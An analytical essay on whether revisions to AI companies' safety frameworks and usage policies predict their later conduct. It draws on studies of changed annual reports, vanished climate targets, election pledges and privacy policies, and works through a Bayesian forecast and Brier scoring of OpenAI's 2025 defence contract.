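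US law requires listed companies to file an annual report, the 10-K, and shorter quarterly ones. Most companies reuse much of the text from their previous report. *Lazy Prices* (Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen, 2018) tested whether the companies that changed their wording most went on to do worse. It compared each of 86,965 annual and 258,271 quarterly reports from 1995 to 2014 with the same company's report from a year earlier.

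They measured similarity in four ways. Jaccard similarity is the number of different words that appear in both texts, divided by the number that appear in either. Take three invented sentences:

- A: We may face a product recall.
- B: We may soon face a product recall.
- C: We may sell a new pump.

A and B share six of seven words, so their similarity is 6/7, or 0.86. A and C share three of nine, which gives 0.33. Cosine similarity also takes account of how often each word appears. If aᵢ and bᵢ are the number of times word i appears in each text, then:

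- cosine similarity = Σaᵢbᵢ / (√Σaᵢ² × √Σbᵢ²)

This gives 0.93 for A and B and 0.50 for A and C. The third measure is the smallest number of edits needed to turn one text into the other. The fourth is the number of words that a comparison program marks as changed, relative to the length of the reports. None of the four distinguishes good news from bad.

Each month, Cohen and colleagues sorted companies into five groups by how much their reports had changed. They then calculated the return on a portfolio that bought the group with the least change and sold short the group with the most. (A short seller sells borrowed shares and profits if the price falls.) With companies weighted by size, the portfolio earned 34 to 58 basis points a month, depending on the measure of similarity. A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point, so the top of that range is about 7 percent a year. The abstract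 gives a much higher figure, 188 basis points a month, but that applies only to changes in the section on risks. The researchers call their results for separate sections suggestive.

The advantage is tiny for any one company. Suppose that monthly returns on individual shares are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If the average gap is 0.58 points a month, a company that rewrote its report would do worse than one that didn't in about 52 percent of months, or 56 percent of years. The portfolio made money because it averaged out this noise across a very large number of companies, which someone watching five AI developers can't do.

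Companies that changed their reports more also had lower profits and sales two quarters later, and there was weaker evidence that more of them went bankrupt. The measures could predict poor performance without distinguishing positive changes from negative ones because 86 percent of the changes were negative in tone. Cohen and colleagues suggest that companies have more reason to add bad news than good because shareholders who sue over disclosure mostly complain that a company left out bad news.

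Every annual report changes a little, so the useful measure was how much a company changed its text compared with other companies. The same probably holds for safety frameworks. Zhu coded twelve of the nineteen revisions in detail and found a weakening in every one, but an unusually heavy revision might still mean more than a light one. Nobody can test this properly yet, because sorting even all nineteen into five groups would leave only three or four in each.

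### Why investors missed the changes

Share prices did not react when companies filed the changed reports, but moved over the following months as the news came out. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with Baxter International, a medical products company. Its annual report of 23 February 2010 mentioned the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) 71 percent more often than the year before, and its Colleague infusion pump 182 percent more often. Baxter's share price barely moved for two months. Then The New York Times reported that the FDA was tightening its rules on such pumps and, ten days later, that Baxter was recalling the Colleague. The shares fell more than 20 percent in the two weeks around the articles.

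Baxter is a hand-picked case, but the researchers also tested inattention more broadly, using the US Securities and Exchange Commission's records of who had downloaded which reports. When more of a report's readers had also downloaded the previous year's, the changes predicted later returns less well, though the difference was statistically significant for only two of the four measures. Prices did move at the time of filing for companies with more such readers. The changes also predicted later returns mainly in the two-thirds of reports that lacked phrases such as "compared to last year", which would have pointed readers to the differences.

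This mechanism is weaker for well-known AI policies. Investors downloaded the average annual report only about 28 times right after its release, whereas The Intercept reported within two days that OpenAI had deleted its ban on military use. Forecasters soon take such an edit into account. Obscure documents, such as a footnote in a framework or a supplement for regulators, may be more like the neglected reports in the study.

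### Later tests of the finding

Other researchers had replicated the results several times by 2019, according to Harvard Magazine's *A key to the markets?* (2019). But patterns that predict share prices usually weaken after the period covered by the original data. *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?* (2022) puts the average decline at 42 percent, and *Publication Bias in Asset Pricing Research* (2022) cites a decline of 50 percent after publication.

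This one may be an exception. Nguyen and Shim (2026), in *Reading Between the Lines*, sorted the 1,000 largest US stocks into three groups by Jaccard similarity. From 1995 to 2025, the companies with the steadiest wording beat those with the most changed wording by about 2.9 percentage points a year. From 2015 to 2025, after the original sample ended, the gap was 4.1 points. Both researchers work for Research Affiliates, an investment manager with a commercial interest in such signals, and they acknowledge that the past decade may have favoured large, stable companies.

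*Attentive Options Traders* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found more mixed results for 1996 to 2017. Among stocks with traded options, the gap was 46 to 58 basis points a month, similar to the original result. There was no significant effect among similar stocks without options, among the larger half of the stocks with options, or in the S&P 500 index of large companies. The last two results are hard to reconcile with Nguyen and Shim's result for large stocks. The two studies used different similarity measures and periods, and Cheng and colleagues left out quarterly reports, so it's not clear which is right about large companies.

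Cheng and colleagues also found that some investors reacted to heavily changed reports. After a company filed one, options that pay out when its shares fall became more expensive relative to options that pay out when they rise. The effect lasted about seven weeks and appeared only when the changes contained many negative words. The options traders were apparently responding to the meaning of the changes, which word counts can't measure. For AI policies, this favours reading each changed clause over scoring how much of the document changed.

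Text changes gave little warning of some of the worst failures. Nguyen and Shim name Enron, WorldCom and Silicon Valley Bank, and explain that fraudsters hide their problems and that a bank run can happen between two reports. Tracking edits would similarly miss cases where AI developers depart from policies they haven't changed. Lauren Cohen told Harvard Magazine that companies might respond to closer reading by adding text and moving passages around, although disclosure law limits how much they can hide.

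### Climate targets that disappeared

Corporate climate targets are more like AI commitments than annual reports are, because the targets are promises and most are voluntary. Lu (2025) examined 1,041 companies with emissions targets that ended in 2020. Of these, 88 missed their targets, 320 had targets that disappeared, and the other 633 presumably met theirs.

Finnair's 2020 target was one of those that disappeared. According to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025), the airline's financial statements for that year didn't mention it and instead included two new targets, to roughly halve emissions by 2025 and to reach net zero by 2045.

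The missing targets make it impossible to calculate the failure rate for the whole group. Among companies whose outcome is known, 12 percent failed (88 of 721). The overall rate would be 39 percent (408 of 1,041) if every company whose target disappeared had missed it, and 8.5 percent if none had. Judging AI companies only by the commitments still on their websites risks a similar error.

Companies faced few consequences for failing. The media covered only three of the 88 failures, and Lu found no significant stock market reaction and no change in the companies' environmental scores. Dropping a target also had few consequences. Silence at the deadline still suggests a miss, because a company that has met its target has good reason to announce it. Silence is weaker evidence if the company dropped the target years earlier, because it may have replaced it with a better one. For AI developers,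 the equivalent warning sign would be a company that stops mentioning a promised test just before a release.

More recent evidence seems to contradict this. *Net Zero Stocktake 2025* (2025) found that rollbacks of net-zero targets "remain the exception" despite a political backlash, and *Emission Impossible* (Tonello, 2026) reports that 84 percent of S&P 500 companies disclosed a climate target in 2025. But many net-zero targets are decades away, and a company can keep a distant target without doing much about it now. Companies with targets due in 2020, by contrast, had to report success, admit failure or say nothing.

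Anthropic's promise to pause fits this pattern. The company kept it while dangerous capabilities were far off, then dropped it in February 2026. In November, it told investors in an amendment to its share prospectus that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. One case can't establish a rule, but a commitment that a company has kept for years without having to act on it deserves less trust than its age suggests. Climate targets also have a number and a date, which most AI commitments lack. The goals in Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap are among the few that researchers could count in the same way.

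### Election pledges, where people keep count

Political parties keep their pledges more often than many voters expect. In *The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges*, Thomson, Moury and colleagues (2016) applied the same definitions of a pledge and of fulfilment across 12 countries. Their 2017 version covers more than 20,000 pledges from 57 election campaigns. Many parties that entered government were highly likely to keep their pledges, and parties that governed alone kept the most. Naurin, Royed and Thomson concluded in their book *Party Mandates and Democracy* that governments in most countries act on a majority of pledges most of the time.

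These studies test unchanged texts rather than edits, so they bear on how far to trust a policy that nobody has revised. They also don't show how much a pledge improves a forecast, because some promised policies would have happened anyway. Parties that stay out of government provide a rough comparison. If, say, 70 percent of governing parties' pledges came true and 45 percent of other parties' did, most of the governing parties' success might reflect what any government would have done. Thomson and colleagues find that the real gap is also substantial, which suggests that it matters who made the promise. The comparison is imperfect because parties that don't expect to govern can make more ambitious promises.

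Parties may keep their pledges because others are keeping track, since they have to face voters again within a few years and opponents will remind voters of what they promised. The studies also don't prove this explanation. *The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges* (2017), an American Journal of Political Science blog post about the study, reports that most citizens are sceptical about pledges in general but can often judge accurately whether a party kept a specific one.

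A party also can't rewrite its manifesto after winning an election, but an AI developer can replace a framework the week before it would apply. A fair count of AI commitments would therefore have to use the text in force on a fixed date and include every commitment in it, including any the developer later deleted. The 53 percent average that Wang and colleagues calculated for the White House commitments isn't comparable with the pledge studies' results, because it measures published evidence rather than kept promises.

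### Privacy policies and legal deadlines

When the law prompts companies to edit their privacy policies, the edits can reveal little about any one company. Amos and colleagues used their collection of policies from more than 130,000 websites to trace the effect of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). *Privacy Policies Across the Ages* (2022) reports that when the GDPR took effect in 2018, policies became longer and many websites introduced new ones. Policies also became harder to read around the time of new regulations.

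Some of these websites changed what they did with people's data, since the law required more than new wording. But the same deadline applied to thousands of others, so an edit made that spring did little to distinguish a company with new plans from one without any. Suppose that 5 percent of websites are about to start selling data, and that in an ordinary quarter 60 percent of those and 10 percent of the rest edit their policies. An edit then raises the probability that a website is about to sell data from 5 to 24 percent. If a legal deadline increases the shares that edit to 95 and 70 percent, an edit raises that probability to less than 7 percent. Edits to AI frameworks that coincide with a deadline under SB 53 or the EU Code of Practice should likewise count for less, unless the particular change wasn't required.

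Amos and colleagues also compared how often the policies mentioned common tracking technologies with earlier measurements of what websites used. The policies consistently failed to disclose common trackers, even though they doubled in length over the two decades. Researchers could discover this because they could measure tracking from outside, whereas outsiders cannot see the safety tests that an AI developer runs before a release.

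### How far the results carry over

| Texts | Size of the study | Can outsiders check the outcome? | Main cost of a false or broken statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company reports | About 345,000 reports | Yes, from accounts and share prices | Lawsuits by shareholders |
| Climate targets | 1,041 companies | Often only if the company reports it | Little that Lu could detect |
| Election pledges | More than 20,000 pledges | Usually, from public records | Lost votes at the next election |
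| Privacy policies | About 1.07 million policies | In part, by examining websites | Action by regulators |
| AI safety frameworks | 19 pairs of versions | Rarely before a release | Criticism and, since 2026, a possible Californian penalty |

Legal liability is the main reason not to apply the stock market result directly to AI companies' policies. A listed company that expects trouble has a reason to change its report before the public finds out, because shareholders may sue if it doesn't. SB 53 gives AI developers a reason to keep their frameworks consistent with their conduct, but doesn't require them to warn anyone that they are considering a change. Some AI developers also publish documents for investors, which are a closer match to listed companies' reports. Anthropic warned in an amendment to its prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for automated research, before reporting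 that it had. Alphabet and Meta have to describe their risks in annual reports, and edits to those passages may be better evidence of what the companies will do next than edits to their safety frameworks.

The small number of AI developers is harder to overcome. *More Data Types More Problems* (2023), which uses the Amos collection, reports an average of 8.4 captures per website. Anthropic has published nine versions of its scaling policy, so its history is about as long as a typical website's, but there aren't thousands of other AI companies to compare it with. Twelve of Zhu's nineteen pairs come from Anthropic and xAI, so the pairs aren't nineteen independent observations.

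Suppose that ten of the nineteen revisions dropped a testing commitment, and that riskier conduct followed four of those ten but only one of the other nine. The difference between 40 percent and 11 percent is large, but chance alone would produce a result at least as unlikely about 30 percent of the time (Fisher's exact test). With ten times as many revisions and the same percentages, chance would produce such a result less than once in a thousand times.

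## Turning an edit into a forecast

With so few revisions to go on, a forecaster has to estimate the likelihood ratio by judgement. It's easy to adjust such a judgement after learning the outcome, so it helps to follow fixed steps and write each one down:

1. Name the act, the deadline and the source that will settle whether the act happened.
2. Choose a base rate, ignoring the edit.
3. List the other reasons the company might have had for the edit.
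4. Estimate the likelihood ratio, allowing for those reasons.
5. Multiply the prior odds by the ratio.
6. Record the forecast with its date and inputs, and score it after the deadline.

OpenAI deleted "military and warfare" from its usage policy on 10 January 2024. A forecaster could have asked that day whether OpenAI would announce a defence contract within eighteen months.

### What counts as a defence contract

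That wording is too loose because it doesn't settle whether two deals described in Lazzaro (2024), *OpenAI is quietly pitching its products to the U.S. military*, would count. In August 2024 Microsoft and Palantir began offering AI services, including OpenAI's GPT-4, to US defence and intelligence agencies on classified systems. OpenAI also partnered with Carahsoft, a company that resells software to the government. The Pentagon did not sign a contract with OpenAI in either case.

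A better question is whether the US Department of Defense will announce, by 10 July 2025, an award made directly to OpenAI, as judged by the department's own contract announcements. It did so 24 days before the deadline, listing a $200 million agreement with OpenAI. Breaking Defense (2025) reported on the agreement when both sides announced it in June. According to Newsio's *OpenAI wins $200 million U.S. defense contract* (2025), it was the first contract with OpenAI on the department's website.

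The award was an "other transaction agreement", which falls outside the usual federal purchasing rules. Poulson points out in *OpenAI contract with US Cyber Command* that such agreements don't have to appear on USASpending.gov, the government's public record of spending. A forecaster who had named that website as its source might have scored the question as a no.

A question about the size of the award would have been even harder to settle. The department put the value at $200 million but committed only $1,999,998 at the start, and OpenAI described the $200 million as a ceiling. HigherGov, a database of government contracts, lists the same agreement as worth up to $1,999,999, after an extension to June 2027 that added one dollar. So the question "Will OpenAI win a contract worth at least $100 million?" has two defensible answers. Asking about the signing instead of the announcement could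 also have changed the answer. The announcement met the deadline, but Biddle dates OpenAI's original deal to July 2025, so the signing might have missed it.

### The forecast in numbers

The inputs here are illustrative, since nobody has measured them.

By January 2024, OpenAI had existed for about eight years, or five full eighteen-month periods, and the Pentagon had not announced an award to it in any of them. Laplace's rule of succession, a common way to estimate the chance of something that has never happened, is (s + 1)/(n + 2), where n is the number of periods and s is the number in which the event occurred. With n = 5 and s = 0, the base rate for an award in the next eighteen months is 1/7, or about 14 percent. That may be too low, because OpenAI had nothing to sell until 2020, so I round it up to 15 percent.

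OpenAI might also have deleted the phrase for reasons that wouldn't lead to an award. It was rewriting the whole page, partly for users who could now build their own chatbots, and might have dropped the phrase in the process. Two of the experts whom The Intercept consulted pointed to Microsoft, a major defence contractor that had invested $13 billion in OpenAI and resold its software. OpenAI might have wanted armed forces to buy its models through Microsoft without signing a contract itself.

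Suppose that, if no award was coming, OpenAI had a 5 percent chance of deleting the phrase while tidying and a 10 percent chance of deleting it to help Microsoft's sales, for a total of 15 percent. Suppose the chance of deletion was 60 percent if an award was coming. The likelihood ratio is then 60/15, or 4. Multiplying the prior odds of 15 to 85 by 4 gives odds of 60 to 85, a probability of 41 percent.

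This calculation ignores OpenAI's part in the cybersecurity competition that DARPA (2023) had announced the previous August. Knowing about it should raise a forecaster's base rate, say to 30 percent, because OpenAI was already willing to work with a military agency. It should also lower the ratio, because OpenAI might have deleted the phrase only to stop its policy from contradicting the DARPA work. If that possibility raises the chance of the edit without an award by 15 percentage points, to 30 percent, the ratio is 60/30, or 2. The odds then go from 30:70 to 60:70, and the forecast is 46 percent.

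That is only slightly higher than 41 percent, but the edit now accounts for 16 points of the forecast instead of 26. A forecaster who raised the base rate to account for DARPA but forgot to lower the ratio would get 63 percent, because they would have counted OpenAI's willingness to do military work twice.

| Base rate | Forecast if the ratio is 2 | Forecast if the ratio is 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 17% |
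| 15% | 26% | 41% |
| 30% | 46% | 63% |
| 50% | 67% | 80% |

In this table, the base rate matters more than the ratio, but arguments about an edit are mostly about what it means and rarely about the base rate.

A forecaster could also double-count by treating OpenAI's statement of 16 January, that it wanted some national security work, as separate evidence from the policy edit. The company made the statement and the edit for much the same reason, so it is safer to estimate one ratio for both than to multiply by a separate ratio for each. If that ratio were 3, the forecast would be 56 percent.

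### Scoring the forecast

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. With f for the forecast probability, and o for the outcome (1 if the act happened and 0 if it didn't):

- Brier score = (f − o)²

A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. The award came, so the 46 percent forecast scores (0.46 − 1)² = 0.29. Someone who ignored the edit and stayed at 30 percent scores 0.49.

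| Forecast | Score if the award comes | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 30%, ignoring the edit | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| 46% | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 63%, counting DARPA twice | 0.14 | 0.40 |

The miscalculated forecast scored best. A single forecast can score well by luck, so forecasters average their scores over many questions. On average, they do best by announcing the probability they believe. If the true probability is p, a forecast of f has an expected score of (f − p)² + p(1 − p), which is lowest, and therefore best, when f equals p. A forecaster who believes 46 percent but announces 63 percent should expect to score about 0.03 worse than by announcing 46 percent.

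An average score is hard to interpret alone because it depends on how difficult the questions were. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* makes the same point about success rates: someone who always predicts correctly that the sun will rise has shown no skill. Forecasters should therefore be compared on the same questions. Measuring how much edits help, if at all, requires two sets of forecasts on those questions, one made with the edits and one made without them.

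### Why edits look more predictive than they are

People remember an edit when the company's behavior changed afterward. Suppose companies delete 100 prohibitions and do the prohibited thing after 10 of the deletions. If journalists later write about 9 of those 10 and 9 of the other 90, a reader will find 18 cases and conclude that companies do the prohibited thing after half of all deletions, when they actually do it after one in ten.

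Edits that tighten a policy are even easier to miss. Zhu found that developers, in their own accounts, failed to identify about half of the edits that strengthened their safety frameworks, and outsiders have less reason to look for them. A forecaster who has seen only edits that weaken policies can't know whether riskier conduct is less common after edits that tighten them.

A prediction as vague as "military work" also lets the forecaster choose the outcome afterwards. If any of ten events would satisfy a prediction, and each has an independent 10 percent chance, the prediction has a 65 percent chance of coming true. A retelling can also obscure the order of events. DARPA announced OpenAI's work on software for the Pentagon five months before the edit, but Lazzaro mentions the deletion first and then cites reports of that work from a week later, which makes the edit look like a warning of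 it.

A long enough window has a similar effect. If a company has a 3 percent chance each month of announcing some defence deal, the chance is 17 percent over six months, 42 percent over eighteen months and 84 percent over five years. The worked example has this weakness. Eighteen months looks like a fair window now that we know the award came in the eighteenth month. But one year would have seemed at least as natural in January 2024, and with that window the answer would have been no.

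Hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable a known outcome was, came up in the comments on a post by Mowshowitz about version 3.0 of Anthropic's scaling policy. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of AI companies, had asked people to credit him for having called the policy empty. One commenter searched for a written prediction and found none. Another recalled that Yudkowsky had made several such predictions in front of more than 30 people at a 2024 event. He may well have been right in advance, but nobody can score a forecast without knowing its wording and probability.

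Mowshowitz predicted in writing that Anthropic would not stop, and promised to admit his error if it paused for an extended period "in a way that is importantly costly". The six-week delay that Anthropic announced in November 2026 probably doesn't meet this condition, but he didn't say how long or how costly the pause had to be, so his critics could argue that it does.

### Which public signs came earlier?

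Policy text is one of several public signs of what a company plans. For the June 2025 award, they appeared in this order:

| Sign | Date | Time before the award |
|---|---|---|
| DARPA names OpenAI as a partner | August 2023 | 22 months |
| OpenAI hires its first outside lobbyists of the period | October 2023 | 20 months |
| OpenAI deletes "military and warfare" | January 2024 | 17 months |
| OpenAI says it wants national security work | January 2024 | 17 months |
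| OpenAI hires a Pentagon adviser to lead its national security partnerships | February 2024 | 16 months |
| Microsoft and Palantir offer GPT-4 on classified systems | August 2024 | 10 months |
| OpenAI and Anduril announce their partnership | December 2024 | 6 months |
| Altman says OpenAI wants to work in national security | April 2025 | 2 months |
| An OpenAI executive describes a project with the Pentagon | June 2025 | 2 weeks |

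DARPA's announcement gave the earliest useful warning. It was also a slightly better guide than policy edits to which companies would win Pentagon prototype contracts in 2025. DARPA had named OpenAI, Anthropic and Google but not xAI or Meta. All five except Meta won contracts, so DARPA's list was wrong only about xAI, while someone relying on loosened policies would have been wrong about both xAI and Meta. But a difference of one company doesn't prove that the list is a better guide, and it's easy to find an indicator that fits the winners once they are public.

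The lobbying records also predate the edit, but they concern general AI policy rather than defence. Bloomberg Law reported that the law firm DLA Piper began lobbying for OpenAI in October 2023 and Akin Gump in November, as Congress considered how to regulate AI. ProPublica's *Lobbying by OpenAI OpCo, LLC* lists the bills in one of the company's lobbying engagements, which cover subjects such as AI research and deceptive election content. None is a defence bill. A company facing new regulation would hire lobbyists whether or not it wanted to sell to the Pentagon, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

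Hiring was better evidence, because a company that doesn't want military customers has little reason to pay specialists in military procurement. Jacobin's *OpenAI Is Bleeding Cash. Its Solution?* counted more than a dozen recruits with long experience in national security. According to Claw Times's summary of Jacobin's investigation, Katrina Mulligan arrived from the Pentagon in February 2024. Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency, joined OpenAI's board that June. These hires made an award more likely, but they all came after the edit. Job advertisements might have revealed the plan sooner, since companies often advertise before they hire. But companies take advertisements down when they fill the posts, so a forecaster would have to save copies at the time, as with policies.

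Executives' statements became more specific as the award approached. In April 2025 Altman said OpenAI "really want[ed] to engage in national security areas", which added little to what the company had said fifteen months earlier. On 2 June Mulligan said she was working on four projects, one involving the Defense Department, according to The Washington Times (2025). Her statement was strong evidence, but it came only two weeks before the award.

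Contract records would have misled anyone who took OpenAI's absence from them as evidence that its models weren't used in defense work. Lazzaro cites a count of 83 active Defense Department contracts for generative AI in October 2024, none of which named OpenAI, but she adds that the named contractors could be partners using its models. She also found no way to tell whether OpenAI staff left that year because of its military plans, since most gave only stock reasons.

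The edit did fairly well on this question. It came after DARPA's announcement but before the hires, the partnerships and every detailed statement. The sources would rank differently on questions about safety testing. Unlike a policy or a contract record, a system card can show which tests were run and who ran them. But the company publishes it with the model or later, so it can help forecast the next release but not the one it describes.

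### What edits did to forecasting questions

If policy edits help predict what companies do, prediction market prices should move when companies make those edits. The closest thing to a before-and-after record is a play-money market, Manifold's *Will Anthropic's RSP security commitments cause them to pause scaling*. Traders bet on whether the security commitments in Anthropic's scaling policy, as they stood in October 2023, would make the company pause for at least a month. Oliver Habryka, a critic of the policy, created the market after a disagreement with Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic.

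Traders on Manifold put the chance at 21 percent in February 2025 and 11 percent by October 2025. Mowshowitz found it near zero on 1 April 2026, five weeks after version 3.0 dropped the promise to pause. The estimate had therefore fallen by about half before the rewrite, in a period when Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards and did not pause.

The later fall isn't a reliable measure of the rewrite's effect either. Habryka had explained that he would settle the market as a no if Anthropic replaced the commitments with ones that weren't strictly stronger. The rewrite therefore pushed the price towards zero under the market's rules, whatever traders thought Anthropic would do. One trader had also objected that a token pause of a month or two would count as a yes, and put the chance of a pause long enough to solve the safety problems at about 5 percent.

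OpenAI's edits have disrupted forecasting questions more directly. In *AI 2025 Forecasts*, Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) surveyed 421 people between November 2024 and January 2025. Among other things, they asked how likely OpenAI was to rate a model "high" for persuasion by the end of 2025, under its safety framework at the time. The median answer was 40 percent. Eight forecasters on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, also arrived at 40 percent on the same question (*OpenAI flags high AI persuasion risk by 2025*). In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework, so nobody could settle the question any more.

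The same edit changed how OpenAI tracked chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. In May the survey's organisers wrote, in a post also published as *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*, that they would have to settle the question on those risks as ambiguous. But after the year ended, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, written with the organisers, counted it as a yes because GPT-5.2 seemed to meet the old definition. The median forecast had been 30 percent, which scores 0.49 if the answer is yes and is not scored if the question is settled as ambiguous. The forecasters' record therefore depended on how the organisers handled OpenAI's edit.

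To guard against this, a question should include the company's full definition and a rule for what happens if the company changes it. Manifold's *The first Anthropic-trained AI system to qualify as ASL-3* was tied to version 1.0 of the scaling policy, which helped, but its creator still added new criteria in May 2025, after Anthropic had replaced that version.

Questions about conduct need the same care when no policy has changed. During Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, traders in Manifold's *Outcomes of the Anthropic vs. US government feud?* objected that the market had treated Hegseth's announcement as a completed supply chain designation. Someone then added an option that required formal paperwork and excluded press releases. On the central question, traders in early March 2026 put the chance that Anthropic would give in at 8 percent, and it didn't. But they were following a public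 dispute, so their success isn't evidence of whether reading policies helps with forecasting.

### A proper test

A proper test would start with a log of every material edit, including edits that strengthen a policy and edits that nobody reported. The people compiling the log should not choose entries for their news value. Zhu's method is a good model because it uses fixed coding rules and records a hash for every file.

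For each edit, researchers would then write a question about whether the company will do something specific by a deadline, and name the source that will settle the answer. They would have to do this before anyone knows the outcome. They would also have to ask the same questions about companies that didn't change the relevant clause. Otherwise, they could learn how often an act follows an edit but not how often it happens without one.

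One group of forecasters would see the edit and another would get the same news without it. This would be difficult with the few edits that are famous, because both groups would already know about them. AI forecasters could be easier to separate. Researchers could give two copies of one system the same information, but include the edit for only one of them. The edit would have to be newer than the system's training data, and neither copy could have web access.

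The researchers would register all the forecasts publicly, wait for the deadlines and compare the two groups' average Brier scores. The number of questions they would need depends on how much the edits improve the forecasts. Suppose the acts happen 20 percent of the time, and edits let forecasters split the questions into a half with a 30 percent chance and a half with a 10 percent chance. The average score would improve only from 0.16 to 0.15, and the researchers would need about 470 independent questions to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that improvement. If edits separated questions with a 45 percent chance from questions with a 5 percent chance, about 120 would be enough.

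Zhu found about 480 material changes in twelve revisions, but dozens of changes in one rewrite may all reflect a single decision, so they don't amount to dozens of independent tests. Including usage policies would add edits, but the test would probably still have to run for several years.

Nobody appears to have run such a test. Zhu measured what developers disclosed about their edits, not what the developers did next. The survey by Binksmith and colleagues recorded predictions in advance but didn't compare people who had read an edit with people who hadn't. A standing panel could run the test for less money than a new project. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes a three-year survey that collects forecasts from AI experts, the public and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records). The Institute had to revise its report because of an error involving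 the framing of one question, so researchers would need to pilot questions about policy edits before relying on the answers.
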